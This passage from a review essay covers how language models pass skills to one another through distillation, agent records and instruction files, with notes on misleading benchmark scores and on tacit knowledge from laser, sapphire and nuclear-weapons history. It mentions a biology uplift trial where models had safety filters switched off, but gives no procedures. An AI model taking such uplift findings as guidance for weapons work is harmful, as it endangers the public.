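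A gain over the control does not prove that the teacher was better than the student. Busbridge and colleagues had earlier worked out when using a teacher in pretraining is worth the compute. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also used teachers in pretraining, pairing 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training with one student design of 1.7 billion parameters. Even teachers that were smaller or less trained than the student could improve it over ordinary pretraining when the researchers tuned the weight given to the teacher.

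### Long agent tasks

A model can answer a mathematics problem in one reply, but much of the commercial value of frontier models now lies in agents, which work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers on such work. Each teacher supplied about 8,100 records of successful attempts at the same tasks, which were used to train Qwen3 students. The students were tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 3.4%, and the last column below is calculated from that score.

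| Teacher | Teacher's score | 32B student's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 17.2% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 20.6% | 48% |

The ratio exaggerates the contrast because a high teacher score widens the gap the student has to close, but the strongest teacher also produced the weakest student when measured in points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the teachers' working habits. Claude finished tasks in 3.8 turns on average and DeepSeek in 7.3, partly because DeepSeek repeatedly inspected files before changing them. When the researchers kept these inspection steps visible to DeepSeek's student but stopped training it to imitate them, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. When they told Claude to inspect files first, its student's score rose from about 15% to 19.5%. A low figure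 for one set of outputs therefore doesn't show the most a teacher could pass on.

The DeepSeek result also depends partly on Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, reference solutions and tests that all four teachers worked from, so even a student trained only on DeepSeek's records relied on a closed American model. Yang and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter student on separate sets of about 15,000 DeepSeek records. It scored 24.3% when the records came from Claude's tasks, and between 17.2% and 19.9% when they came from another collection of tasks, Nemotron-Terminal. Claude's writing may explain part of that difference, but its tasks were also based on real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, which may have helped.

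Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, also found that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. Of the five teachers they compared, GPT-5.3-Codex performed best on the tasks but was the worst at teaching them. The choice of tasks mattered even more than the choice of teacher. With the teacher and the number of records fixed, an 8-billion-parameter student scored between 0% and 32% on software repairs, depending on which of 95 sources the tasks came from.

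In other experiments, students gained more from stronger teachers. *ForkLeft* (2026) taught diffusion language models, which fill in text in parallel instead of one token after another, and gains rose with every step up in teacher strength. Going from a weaker to a stronger teacher raised one student's average gain from 1.5 to 3.2 points. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models learn poorly from strong models' traces, but *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found this only on some tasks and in some settings. Nobody can yet predict a student's gain from its teacher's benchmark score.

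*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) provides the clearest case for a closed teacher. It taught Qwen3 students to operate simulated everyday apps in a test called AppWorld. The teacher was either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 89.3%, or an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which scored 60.7%. Each teacher supplied 270 task records.

| Student | Untaught | Best result with the open teacher | Best result with GPT-5.6 Luna |
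|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 29.8% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna closed 50% of the gap for the small student and 61% for the large one when the baseline is the untaught student. It closed 25% and 49% when the baseline is the student taught by the open teacher. In this case the closed model clearly supplied something that the open teacher did not, though a stronger open-weight model might have supplied more of it. GPT-5.6 Luna also took about as many turns per task as the open teacher, so its records probably included the steps that students of Claude seem to have missed.

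None of these controls practised the task without a teacher. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) included a control that did, learning from its own verified successes, and it scored 52.1. A student trained with the full method, which let it consult an adviser model during training, scored 59.8 when tested without the adviser. The adviser therefore added 7.7 points, much less than a comparison with an untrained student would suggest.

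A weak student may gain little from reinforcement learning because it has no successes to learn from. Raoof and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on an untaught 8-billion-parameter model, and its average on three agent tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they first fine-tuned the model on a teacher's records, its average reached 15.1%, and the same kind of reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%. The teacher wrote none of the material used in that last step, but the gain would not have happened without some such start. The gain therefore counts as leakage under the counterfactual definition, unless the developer could have got the first examples elsewhere.

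The size of these gains also depends on how old the student model is. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before teaching and 52.8% after. Its starting score was well above the 26.2% that Raoof and colleagues' Qwen3-32B student reached after training on 100,000 teacher records. A study that uses an old base model for consistency can overstate what a developer with a current one would gain.

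### How scores mislead

Some tests are so easy to pass that they hide the gap between student and teacher. In *Ontology-Amplified Distillation and Contextuality Auditing for Sovereign Enterprise Language Models*, Tuan (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model partly on GPT-5's answers and tested both models on 40 Vietnamese financial tasks. Each passed 36. But an answer passed if it contained at least one of the task's technical terms, even if it was wrong, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Tuan acknowledges both limits and doesn't claim the models are equivalent.

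A narrow test, even a sound one, supports only a narrow conclusion. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five proprietary models to predict which parts of a document attract readers' attention, and an 8-billion-parameter student trained on their scores kept 90% of the group's advantage over a simple baseline. This is an impressive transfer of one skill, but the test did not measure whether the student could write the document or do anything else the five teachers can do.

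Contamination, where test problems or close copies turn up in training data, can bias the result in either direction. If a teacher has memorised the test and writes similar problems for the student, the taught score is too high. If the test was in the base model's pretraining data, the control score is too high as well, and the leak looks smaller than it is. Kopiczko and colleagues guarded against the first problem in their software experiment by excluding all twelve code repositories that the test's tasks come from. Few outsiders can rule out the second, because developers seldom publish pretraining data.

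The test set-up can also shift scores. Yang and colleagues report that the untaught Qwen3-32B scored 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Raoof and colleagues report 7.5%, the better of its scores under two software frameworks for running the agent. Raoof and colleagues' taught student gained 22.8 points over the lower figure, but 18.7 over the higher one. An untaught model may also fail agent tests because it doesn't know the format for issuing commands, so giving it a few examples of the format would make it a fairer control.

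Finally, a student may improve only on the kind of task it practised, or get worse at others, as Cheng and colleagues found when they taught one ability at a time. Raoof and colleagues held back five tests until they had finished designing their training data. Their 32-billion-parameter student improved on all five, but its score rose from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial research and only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a set of programming exercises in several languages. An average over the five tests would hide how much the gains varied between unfamiliar kinds of work.

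Microsoft AI makes a general argument from this worry in its 2026 report on the model MAI-Thinking-1. It says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" because, in Tuan's summary, distilled intelligence is less steerable and less robust than intelligence trained from scratch. Microsoft's developers also distil from their own models, so the objection is to depending on another company's model. A proper test of the argument would take two models with equal scores on the practised tasks, one distilled and one not, and give both unfamiliar tasks.

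The closest comparison in the agent studies is between two 8-billion-parameter students that Raoof and colleagues trained. One learned from 100,000 teacher records. The other learned from about 10,000 and then practised by reinforcement learning. The first scored higher on software repairs (38.9% against 31.9%), but the second averaged higher on the five held-back tests (30.0% against 28.4%). The held-back results slightly favour Microsoft's position, though both students began with a teacher, and the 1.6-point difference could easily be noise.

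## Teaching through explanations and written instructions

A student model that trains on a teacher's traces learns the teacher's way of solving each problem, even when it doesn't suit the student. Tutoring starts from the student's mistakes. The teacher explains why an answer is right, adapts the explanation to the student, or writes instructions for the student to read while it works. Written instructions require no training because they go into the student's context (the text a model can read when it answers) and don't change its weights. A developer can therefore undo their effect by removing them.

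### Explaining problems to a weaker model

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) used a larger Flan-T5 model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several facts to answer. Without help, the student wrote its own explanation and then answered. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's. The researchers checked a sample of the teacher's explanations by hand and found that they supplied relevant facts without stating the answer. The student got 58% right with its own explanations and up to 63% with the teacher's. When the researchers swapped the roles, the larger model did worse the more it relied on the smaller one's explanations.

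The researchers also let the teacher choose which questions to explain. The teacher used a few examples of the student's answers, with and without help, to predict how much each explanation would raise the student's confidence in the right answer. It then explained the questions with the largest predicted rise first. Accuracy peaked at 71% with 40% of the questions explained and fell to 63% when the teacher explained everything, because the teacher makes mistakes too. But this ranking used the correct answers, which a real tutor may not have. With a fifth of the questions explained, the gain was up to 7 points when the teacher had the answer key and up to 2 when it relied on its own answers.

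Personalising the explanations helped less. The teacher was given human explanations that had turned the student's wrong answers into right ones, and wrote similar ones. When a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model taught a 7-billion-parameter one this way, the student scored 2.4 points higher than with ordinary explanations, but the p-value was 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Those gains were all on questions that the teacher had explained. To test whether explanations also helped with other questions, Saha and colleagues put a growing set of explained examples in the small LLaMA model's prompt. Its accuracy on the other questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. With similar examples that contained only questions and answers, it rose to 59%, so more than half of the improvement did not need the explanations. The student was never trained on the examples, and the improvement depended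 on keeping them in the prompt.

Later work tested whether models can tell what a learner is missing. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models the route a learner had taken through a network of points with rewards, and let them reveal one connection to the learner. Most models chose as if they were working out which connections the learner didn't know about. The learner was hypothetical, though, so the experiment didn't measure how much a student would gain. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed some of a model's knowledge and then tried to restore it. Coaching by dialogue gave steadier gains than retraining on the original questions and answers. However, the model was recovering old knowledge, which may be much easier than acquiring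 new knowledge.

### Teachers that train to explain

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, which does not necessarily make it good at explaining them. At the Japanese company Sakana AI, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for explanations that help a student. The teacher gets both the question and the solution, and only has to write the reasoning that connects them. Leaving out some extra weight on the worst tokens, its reward is

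reward = average log p_student(solution | question, explanation) − λ · D

where D measures how far the student's token probabilities for the explanation are from the teacher's, when the student has seen only the question and the teacher has also seen the solution. The number λ sets how much D counts.

Suppose the question asks what values x⁴ + 4x² + 4 can take when x is zero or more. The solution is every number from 4 upwards. An explanation that only stated this would make the solution nearly certain, so the first term would be high. But a student that had seen only the question would assign that statement a low probability, so D would also be high. If the explanation instead points out that every term grows with x, then puts x = 0 to get 4, the student could have found each step plausible by itself. The second term therefore favours reasoning that a student can reuse on other problems.

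The researchers fine-tuned Qwen students on the teacher's explanations. They compared these students with others trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's much larger R1, which another pipeline had cleaned up. Both groups had the same questions and solutions, so only the reasoning that linked them differed. The table shows average scores on two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond.

| Student | Untaught | R1 traces, 1,000 examples | Small teacher, 1,000 examples | R1 traces, 17,000 examples | Small teacher, 17,000 examples |
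|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

A small teacher can train a student more than four times its size. The 32B student's lead over R1 in the last pair of columns is small, and most of it comes from solving one extra problem on a 30-problem competition. With 1,000 examples the lead is nearly 6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. As a control, the researchers also trained the 7B student by reinforcement learning alone, on a different set of mathematics problems, and it reached only 40.8.

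The explanations also worked on a task the teacher had never trained on. In the countdown game, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The teacher wrote explanations for 16,000 solved puzzles, and a student trained on them did better on 1,000 new puzzles than a model trained on the game by reinforcement learning. The improvement is in the student's weights, so it remains without the teacher.

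Saha and colleagues found that a weaker teacher made a stronger student perform worse. Sakana's teacher probably avoided this because it starts from the solution and so has much less to get wrong. It still relied partly on a larger model, since Cetin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on an open dataset of reasoning traces from R1 before the reinforcement learning. Even so, Sakana's result suggests that developers who have problems with known solutions have less need of a frontier model to explain them. This kind of teacher needs a solution to start from, so it can't be used for problems that nobody has solved.

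### Instruction files

Since 2025, developers have increasingly put a tutor's advice into "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples, that an agent opens when a task needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, including intrusion detection and the analysis of company filings. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skill files and 50.5% with them. Under the same agent software, GLM 5.1 rose from 32.7% to 58.4% and GPT-5.5 from 51.5% to 67.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose only from 16.0% to 20.1%. A student model seems to need a fair amount of ability before instructions help it much. Vals AI, which runs the same benchmark on newer models, reports gains of up to 25.4 points.

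Human experts supplied the files, so none of this is leakage from a stronger model. When three of the systems wrote their own files before starting work, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no file. Some never opened their files, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

Strong models write much better files if they can test and revise them. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft a file for each task, try it out, and revise it using failure reports from a second Claude session. Claude's pass rate rose from 30.6% to 71.1% with its own files, and was 53.5% with the human files. When the researchers gave Claude's files to other models, DeepSeek V3's pass rate rose from 13.0% to 48.8%, and Mistral Large 3's from 4.9% to 43.1%.

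So both models did better with a file than Claude did without one. This is weaker evidence of a leak than it appears, because Claude had refined each file on the same task that the other models then faced, using up to five pass-or-fail verdicts from the benchmark's hidden tests. Each file was therefore close to a worked solution. A weak model can evidently carry out a procedure that a strong one found by trial and error, but we can't tell from these results how it would do on a different task.

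### Whether the author has to be stronger

Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, tested files on tasks that had played no part in writing them, and compared files by different authors. These are the scores of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Task | No file | Its own file | File by a 27B Qwen model | File by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.2% | 56.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
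| Web search | 26.3% | 43.1% | 40.4% | 39.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 24.3% | 33.6% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Questions about long documents | 35.9% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 40.5% |
| Simulated household | 34.7% | 63.4% | 70.2% | none |

The right control is the instruction file the student model writes for itself, since it represents what the student could have learned from practice. Compared with that file, one written by a stronger model raised the student's scores by 15 to 17 points on spreadsheets and 7 in the simulated household, and made little difference elsewhere. Most of the gain from instruction files would therefore not count as leakage, because the student could have written one nearly as good.

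Instruction files can also lower performance when they don't suit the model that reads them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's file of spreadsheet instructions cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The file prescribed workarounds that a small model needs, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill Transfer* that files which helped a strong model made weaker ones worse in six of eight set-ups, apparently because the files left out steps that the strong model takes without being told.

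Their remedy comes closest to personalised teaching in this line of work. A strong and a weak model attempt the same 20 or so tasks. Another model breaks both attempts into labelled steps, such as preparing, acting and checking, and lines them up to find what the weak model skipped or did badly. An editing model then rewrites the file to spell those steps out, and the weak model tries again, for up to six rounds. On 200 separate spreadsheet tasks, GPT-4.1 mini scored 15.5% with no file, 25.5% with Anthropic's published spreadsheet file and 48.5% with the rewritten one. The strong model, GPT-5.4, scored 67.5% with the published file.

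The best control was a file that another method had improved using only the weak model's own failures. The weak model scored 36.5% with this file, so watching the strong model added 12 points and closed 39% of the remaining gap. That was the most favourable case. For GPT-5.4 mini, the same comparison gave 51.5% against 50.0% on spreadsheets and no difference on data analysis.

The gains extend to related tasks. The rewritten spreadsheet file raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 44.4% to 69.2% on a different set of questions about tables. It also raised GPT-5.4's own score on the original benchmark from 67.5% to 76.5%, so the gap between the two models shrank by less than the student's score rose.

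### Why files spread, and how far they reach

A training set is useful only to developers who can run the training, and they have to repeat it for every new base model. An instruction file works as soon as an agent opens it, and the same file can work with models from several companies. Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million public skill files, up from 37,000 in a January 2026 snapshot, and the typical main instruction file is only about 1,200 tokens long. Hugging Face's *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (2026) walks readers through a tool that uses large models to write such files for smaller ones. Once one customer with access to the strong model has produced a file, anyone who downloads it can use it without sending a request to that model's provider. A company that has paid for a private training set, by contrast, has a strong incentive not to share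 it.

Public files interfere with one another. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, found that models followed 93% to 99% of a file's rules when it was loaded alone, but about 61% when a second file for the same job was also loaded. When Claude Opus 5.5 merged the files into one, all seven models, some as small as 4 billion parameters, followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could be followed together. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) argues that nearly all measurements of skills use a file hand-picked for the task. Gains from whatever files happen to be installed may well be smaller.

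Evidence about frontier capabilities is limited. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o's files scored 98.5% in the simulated household, above GPT-4o's own 96.3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 85.9% there with no file. A more striking result comes from *Branch2Skill* (2026), where a file that GPT-5.5 had helped to write raised GPT-5.4 mini's score on a hard mathematics benchmark from 14.7% to 36.3%, close to GPT-5.5's score with no file (37.6%). Yet the Qwen models in *WikiSkill* gained about as much on that benchmark from files they had written themselves, and in *Branch2Skill* a file from one set of olympiad problems added only about 3 points on another set. In *SkillOpt* (2026), smaller versions of GPT-5.4 gained 3 to 9 points from its files.

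None of these studies quite runs the experiment that would settle the matter, in which a frontier model writes instructions for work that only frontier models can do, and a weaker model then uses them on different work of the same kind. Lan and colleagues expect a limit, because spelling out a missing step helps only a model that can carry it out. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 22.0% on spreadsheet tasks with no instruction file and 26.0% with one rewritten for it, while its teacher scored 59.5%.

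## What research on tacit knowledge says about copying skills

Written instructions have limits for people as well as for models. Sociologists of science found this when they studied attempts to copy experiments and weapons from written descriptions. They use the term "tacit knowledge" for what the descriptions leave out. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi put forward the idea in the 1950s. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but hardly any can explain, and which children learn by trial and error.

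Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. Later writers disagree about how much of it could never be written down and how much simply hasn't been. If the skills of AI models were the kind that cannot be written down, a competitor who sees only a model's text should struggle to copy them.

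### A laser that nobody built from the papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got past about half that pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to in the summer of 1971, and interviewed their scientists. He later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories where the technique had originated.

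Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them someone had moved between laboratories for a long stay. The teacher's own experience also mattered. Two scientists described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

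Part of the explanation is ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to prove that the authors did the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

The laser builders also left out details that they did not know were important. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Written detail could even hinder a builder. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, took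 them to mean that the electrodes needed very precise machining, and could not manage it. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins accepted that a laboratory working only from publications might reinvent the laser. He also admitted picking a favourable case, a new field in which the skill showed up in visible objects. After failing to build its own laser, one British laboratory bought one, which gave it the beam but not the skill of making a laser.

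### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

His study of sapphire is a stricter test, because the people trying to copy the technique were experts in nearly the same work. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away, and physicists wanted mirrors with a high Q for gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

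In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group continued alone, at one point spending three weeks trying twenty ways to hang a crystal, and then learned from Moscow that the crystal was a poor one. The Russian physicist returned in June 1999, and after another week's work he and the group measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

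Much of what they had learned was how to hang the crystal without losing energy. The Russian used fine silk thread instead of Glasgow's steel piano wire, and he made the suspension much shorter. The thread needed grease, and pork fat was already recommended in a Russian book, but the right amount couldn't be specified in writing. He sometimes got it right by running the thread behind his ear. Before he believed a low reading, he also made many more small adjustments than the Glasgow group would have thought worthwhile.

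Collins uses the case to separate five kinds of tacit knowledge. In the table, the examples from the laser study are a rough fit.

| Kind | Why writing fails to carry it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Its holders keep it back, or the journal has no room | Laser builders who answered only direct questions |
| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different details, so neither asks nor tells | The very short suspension |
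| Ostensive | Showing conveys it and words do not | The right amount of grease |
| Unrecognised | Its holders do not know that it matters | The length of the capacitor's lead |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language grammatically |

A few days in Moscow also led the Glasgow group to trust the Russian results, although they had not yet seen a high reading, and this trust kept them going through months of failure. Collins therefore suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result took. People trying to copy a result benefit a good deal from knowing that it can be done and roughly how long to persist.

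### Weapons that were hard to copy

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the theory, because governments have put enormous resources into copying them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of the American weapons laboratories for a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physics was largely known when Los Alamos opened in 1943, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

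By the 1980s, bomb designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on what they called judgement. A prediction of a bomb's yield counted as pretty good if it came within 25%. New designers took about five years to become useful. One experienced designer tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but gave up.

In June 1945 a spy gave Soviet designers a detailed description of the first American bomb, and they set out to copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that this took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain took longer still, even though it had scientists who had worked on the original, and its bomb had a noticeably different design. But slow progress is not by itself evidence of missing know-how. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, and Dennis's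 *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a list of what a new nuclear state needs, including materials, processing plants, money and a test site. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

Researchers have made similar arguments about other weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied state and terrorist bioweapons programmes, attributes many of their failures to organisations that did not let specialists work together and build up shared skill. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War, whereas China has had much more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber-espionage.

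### Ranking the ways to teach

In 1976 a task force of American officials and industrialists studied which kinds of contact with foreigners transfer technology. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Panels from four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors) rated the effectiveness of seventeen ways of transferring technology, and the ratings closely tracked how actively the technology's owner taught. The most effective were factories handed over ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchanges and training. Engineering documents and consulting ranked in the middle, and product sales, sales literature and trade exhibits ranked at the bottom. The panels also thought that taking a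 product apart rarely reveals how to design and make the current version.

The report describes active teaching as a loop in which the receiver asks for specific information, applies it, learns from the result and asks again, usually for several years. This works if the receiver has a clear, funded goal, competent people and adequate supporting industry. A receiver taught this way gets not only a product but also know-how it can use to make further advances of its own.

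The ranking rests on the panels' experience, and the task force calls it arbitrary and warns against treating it as a measurement. Most panel members worked for companies that made high-technology products, and the report recommended easing controls on many product sales, so they had a commercial interest in rating sales low. Still, the ranking is consistent with what Collins found among the laser builders.

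Paid access to an AI model is hard to place in this ranking. Commercially it resembles a product sale, which ranks near the bottom, but a customer can ask a question, try the answer and ask again, which is the loop the report associates with the most effective transfers. The answers concern the customer's task, though, and reveal little about how anyone built the model. An API may therefore be an active way to transfer the model's skills but only a passive way to transfer knowledge of how to make such a model.

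### Unwritten or unwritable

Some economists think the literature overstates the importance of tacit knowledge. Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that much so-called tacit knowledge is simply unwritten, and that people write it down when the benefit exceeds the cost. Experts may also stop consulting a manual they all know by heart, and an outsider can then mistake their shared training for knowledge that can't be put into words.

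Collins's own cases give them some support. The capacitor problem that stumped skilled physicists takes two sentences to explain once someone has recognised it. By 1974 an unusually thorough article on the TEA laser had appeared, with scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers, though the first laboratory to follow it still began by telephoning the authors. Collins expects much unrecognised knowledge to become explicit as a science matures, and companies can build some of the rest into equipment that is ready to use. Pinch (2013), a fellow sociologist, also questions some of the examples Collins bases his account on.

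Even so, people usually codify a skill late, because they can write down what matters only after they discover that it matters. At the frontier of a field, they often haven't discovered it yet. A fast follower would then face a real barrier even if the whole skill could be put into words, though the barrier would shrink with time.

The dispute is most active in biology, where Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper that assessments of AI models exaggerate the protection that tacit knowledge gives. The best evidence comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five practical tasks without human guidance. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the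 providers' safety filters switched off. Only 5.2% of the people with models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference of one person.

This was weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards suggests they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6).

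The trial partly supports both sides of the dispute. Human cells were grown successfully by 55% of the people without models and 69% of those with them. The researchers had expected this to be hard for beginners, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. The result suggests that people had overestimated how much this task depends on tacit knowledge, or that videos can convey that knowledge, since both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, which is a failure of explicit knowledge.

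Models seem to help beginners more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both studies measure how well models teach people, who must understand the advice, judge whether it is right and, in the laboratory, carry it out by hand. The results help in assessing the dangers of spreading such abilities, but they are weak evidence of how well a model teaches another model.

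### When the answer is the performance

The laser papers described a skill practiced at a lab bench, whereas a language model writing a proof or a program practices its skill in the text itself. A student model that trains on a million such texts is therefore more like an apprentice watching a craftsman than a physicist reading a journal. Fine-tuning makes every regular feature of the texts more probable in the student's output, including features nobody has noticed.

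A skill that nobody can state may still pass through text. Collins's example of uncognizable knowledge was the ability to form acceptable phrases in one's native language, which he thought people could acquire only by apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models acquire this ability from written text, without a list of rules. Pretraining is arguably a form of emulation, so this doesn't refute Collins, but it removes the need for personal contact. Collins later held that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to its individual members, according to Taber's review of his 2010 book. A large collection of a society's writing evidently carries some of that knowledge too.

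The experiments with terminal agents include a close parallel to the laser case. The student model trained on DeepSeek's records learned to inspect files first because the records showed that step, and nobody had to know it was useful. Shared records can therefore transfer knowledge that nobody has recognised, provided the teacher actually performs the step.

A model can also answer far more questions than a laboratory can. The British laboratory that helped most of the others with their lasers became harder to approach as enquiries piled up, and one of the inventors told Collins that a year of invitations had halted his own programme. A model can answer millions, including slightly different versions of the same question, so a developer who doesn't know which detail matters can ask about all of them. Reasoning traces, where a provider shows them, help further because they record steps that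 human experts leave out as obvious.

Skills also pass through intermediaries more easily between AI models than between people. In Collins's study, nobody could teach others to build the laser without having built one. The open-weight model that taught Llama mathematics had itself learned from R1. Once a model has learned a skill, its answers can teach that skill to another model without the original provider seeing the exchange.

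This applies to skills that a model uses in text or code. The analogy with the laboratories is stronger when the last step is physical, or when success depends on judging a situation that the record does not show.

### Copying a skill and making the next advance

A model's answers contain very little about how its developer made it. The developer chose which documents to train on and which to throw out, designed the scoring programs for reinforcement learning, abandoned runs that were going badly and kept thousands of processors working together. An answer about tax law is shaped by those choices but does not reveal them. Asking the model about them directly does not help much either, because its training text need not include any record of them, and even a fluent account of its own training may be invented.

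This is close to the Bucy report's distinction between a product and the know-how to design and manufacture it. A company that distils a model gets more than someone who buys a product, because it ends up with its own model, which it can copy and modify. But it gets much less than a company that receives a factory along with people to teach its staff. On this reasoning, a developer that relied entirely on distillation would come near the teacher model's abilities on the skills it had copied, then have to wait for a better model to distil.

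The weapons programmes also suggest that easy copying leaves the copier with less expertise. Soviet and British designers had to work out for themselves much of what the written description left out, and doing so trained people in each country who could design the next weapon. A developer that trains a model on another model's answers skips some of the failed experiments from which its staff would have learned.

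But few developers rely on distillation entirely, and a copied skill can be a starting point for independent progress. Raoof and colleagues' student gained much from reinforcement learning only after it had trained on a teacher's records. A developer that saves months on ordinary skills can also spend them on its own research. Some know-how spreads without distillation. DeepSeek published its method of training by reinforcement learning, and engineers take what they know to new employers, as the laser builders did. A released model also shows every competitor that its abilities are achievable. Part of what the Glasgow group learned in Moscow was likewise that a result could be achieved.

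The distinction is weakest when the skill being copied is AI research. A student model that had learned to write training code, design experiments and diagnose failed runs would help its developer build the next model, even if the teacher's outputs contained nothing about how the teacher was made. The developer would still lack the records kept by the teacher's company of what had failed, and would have to repeat some of those failures. Raoof and colleagues' student models learned software repair, which is only a small part of such work.

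## How much real models owe to other companies' models

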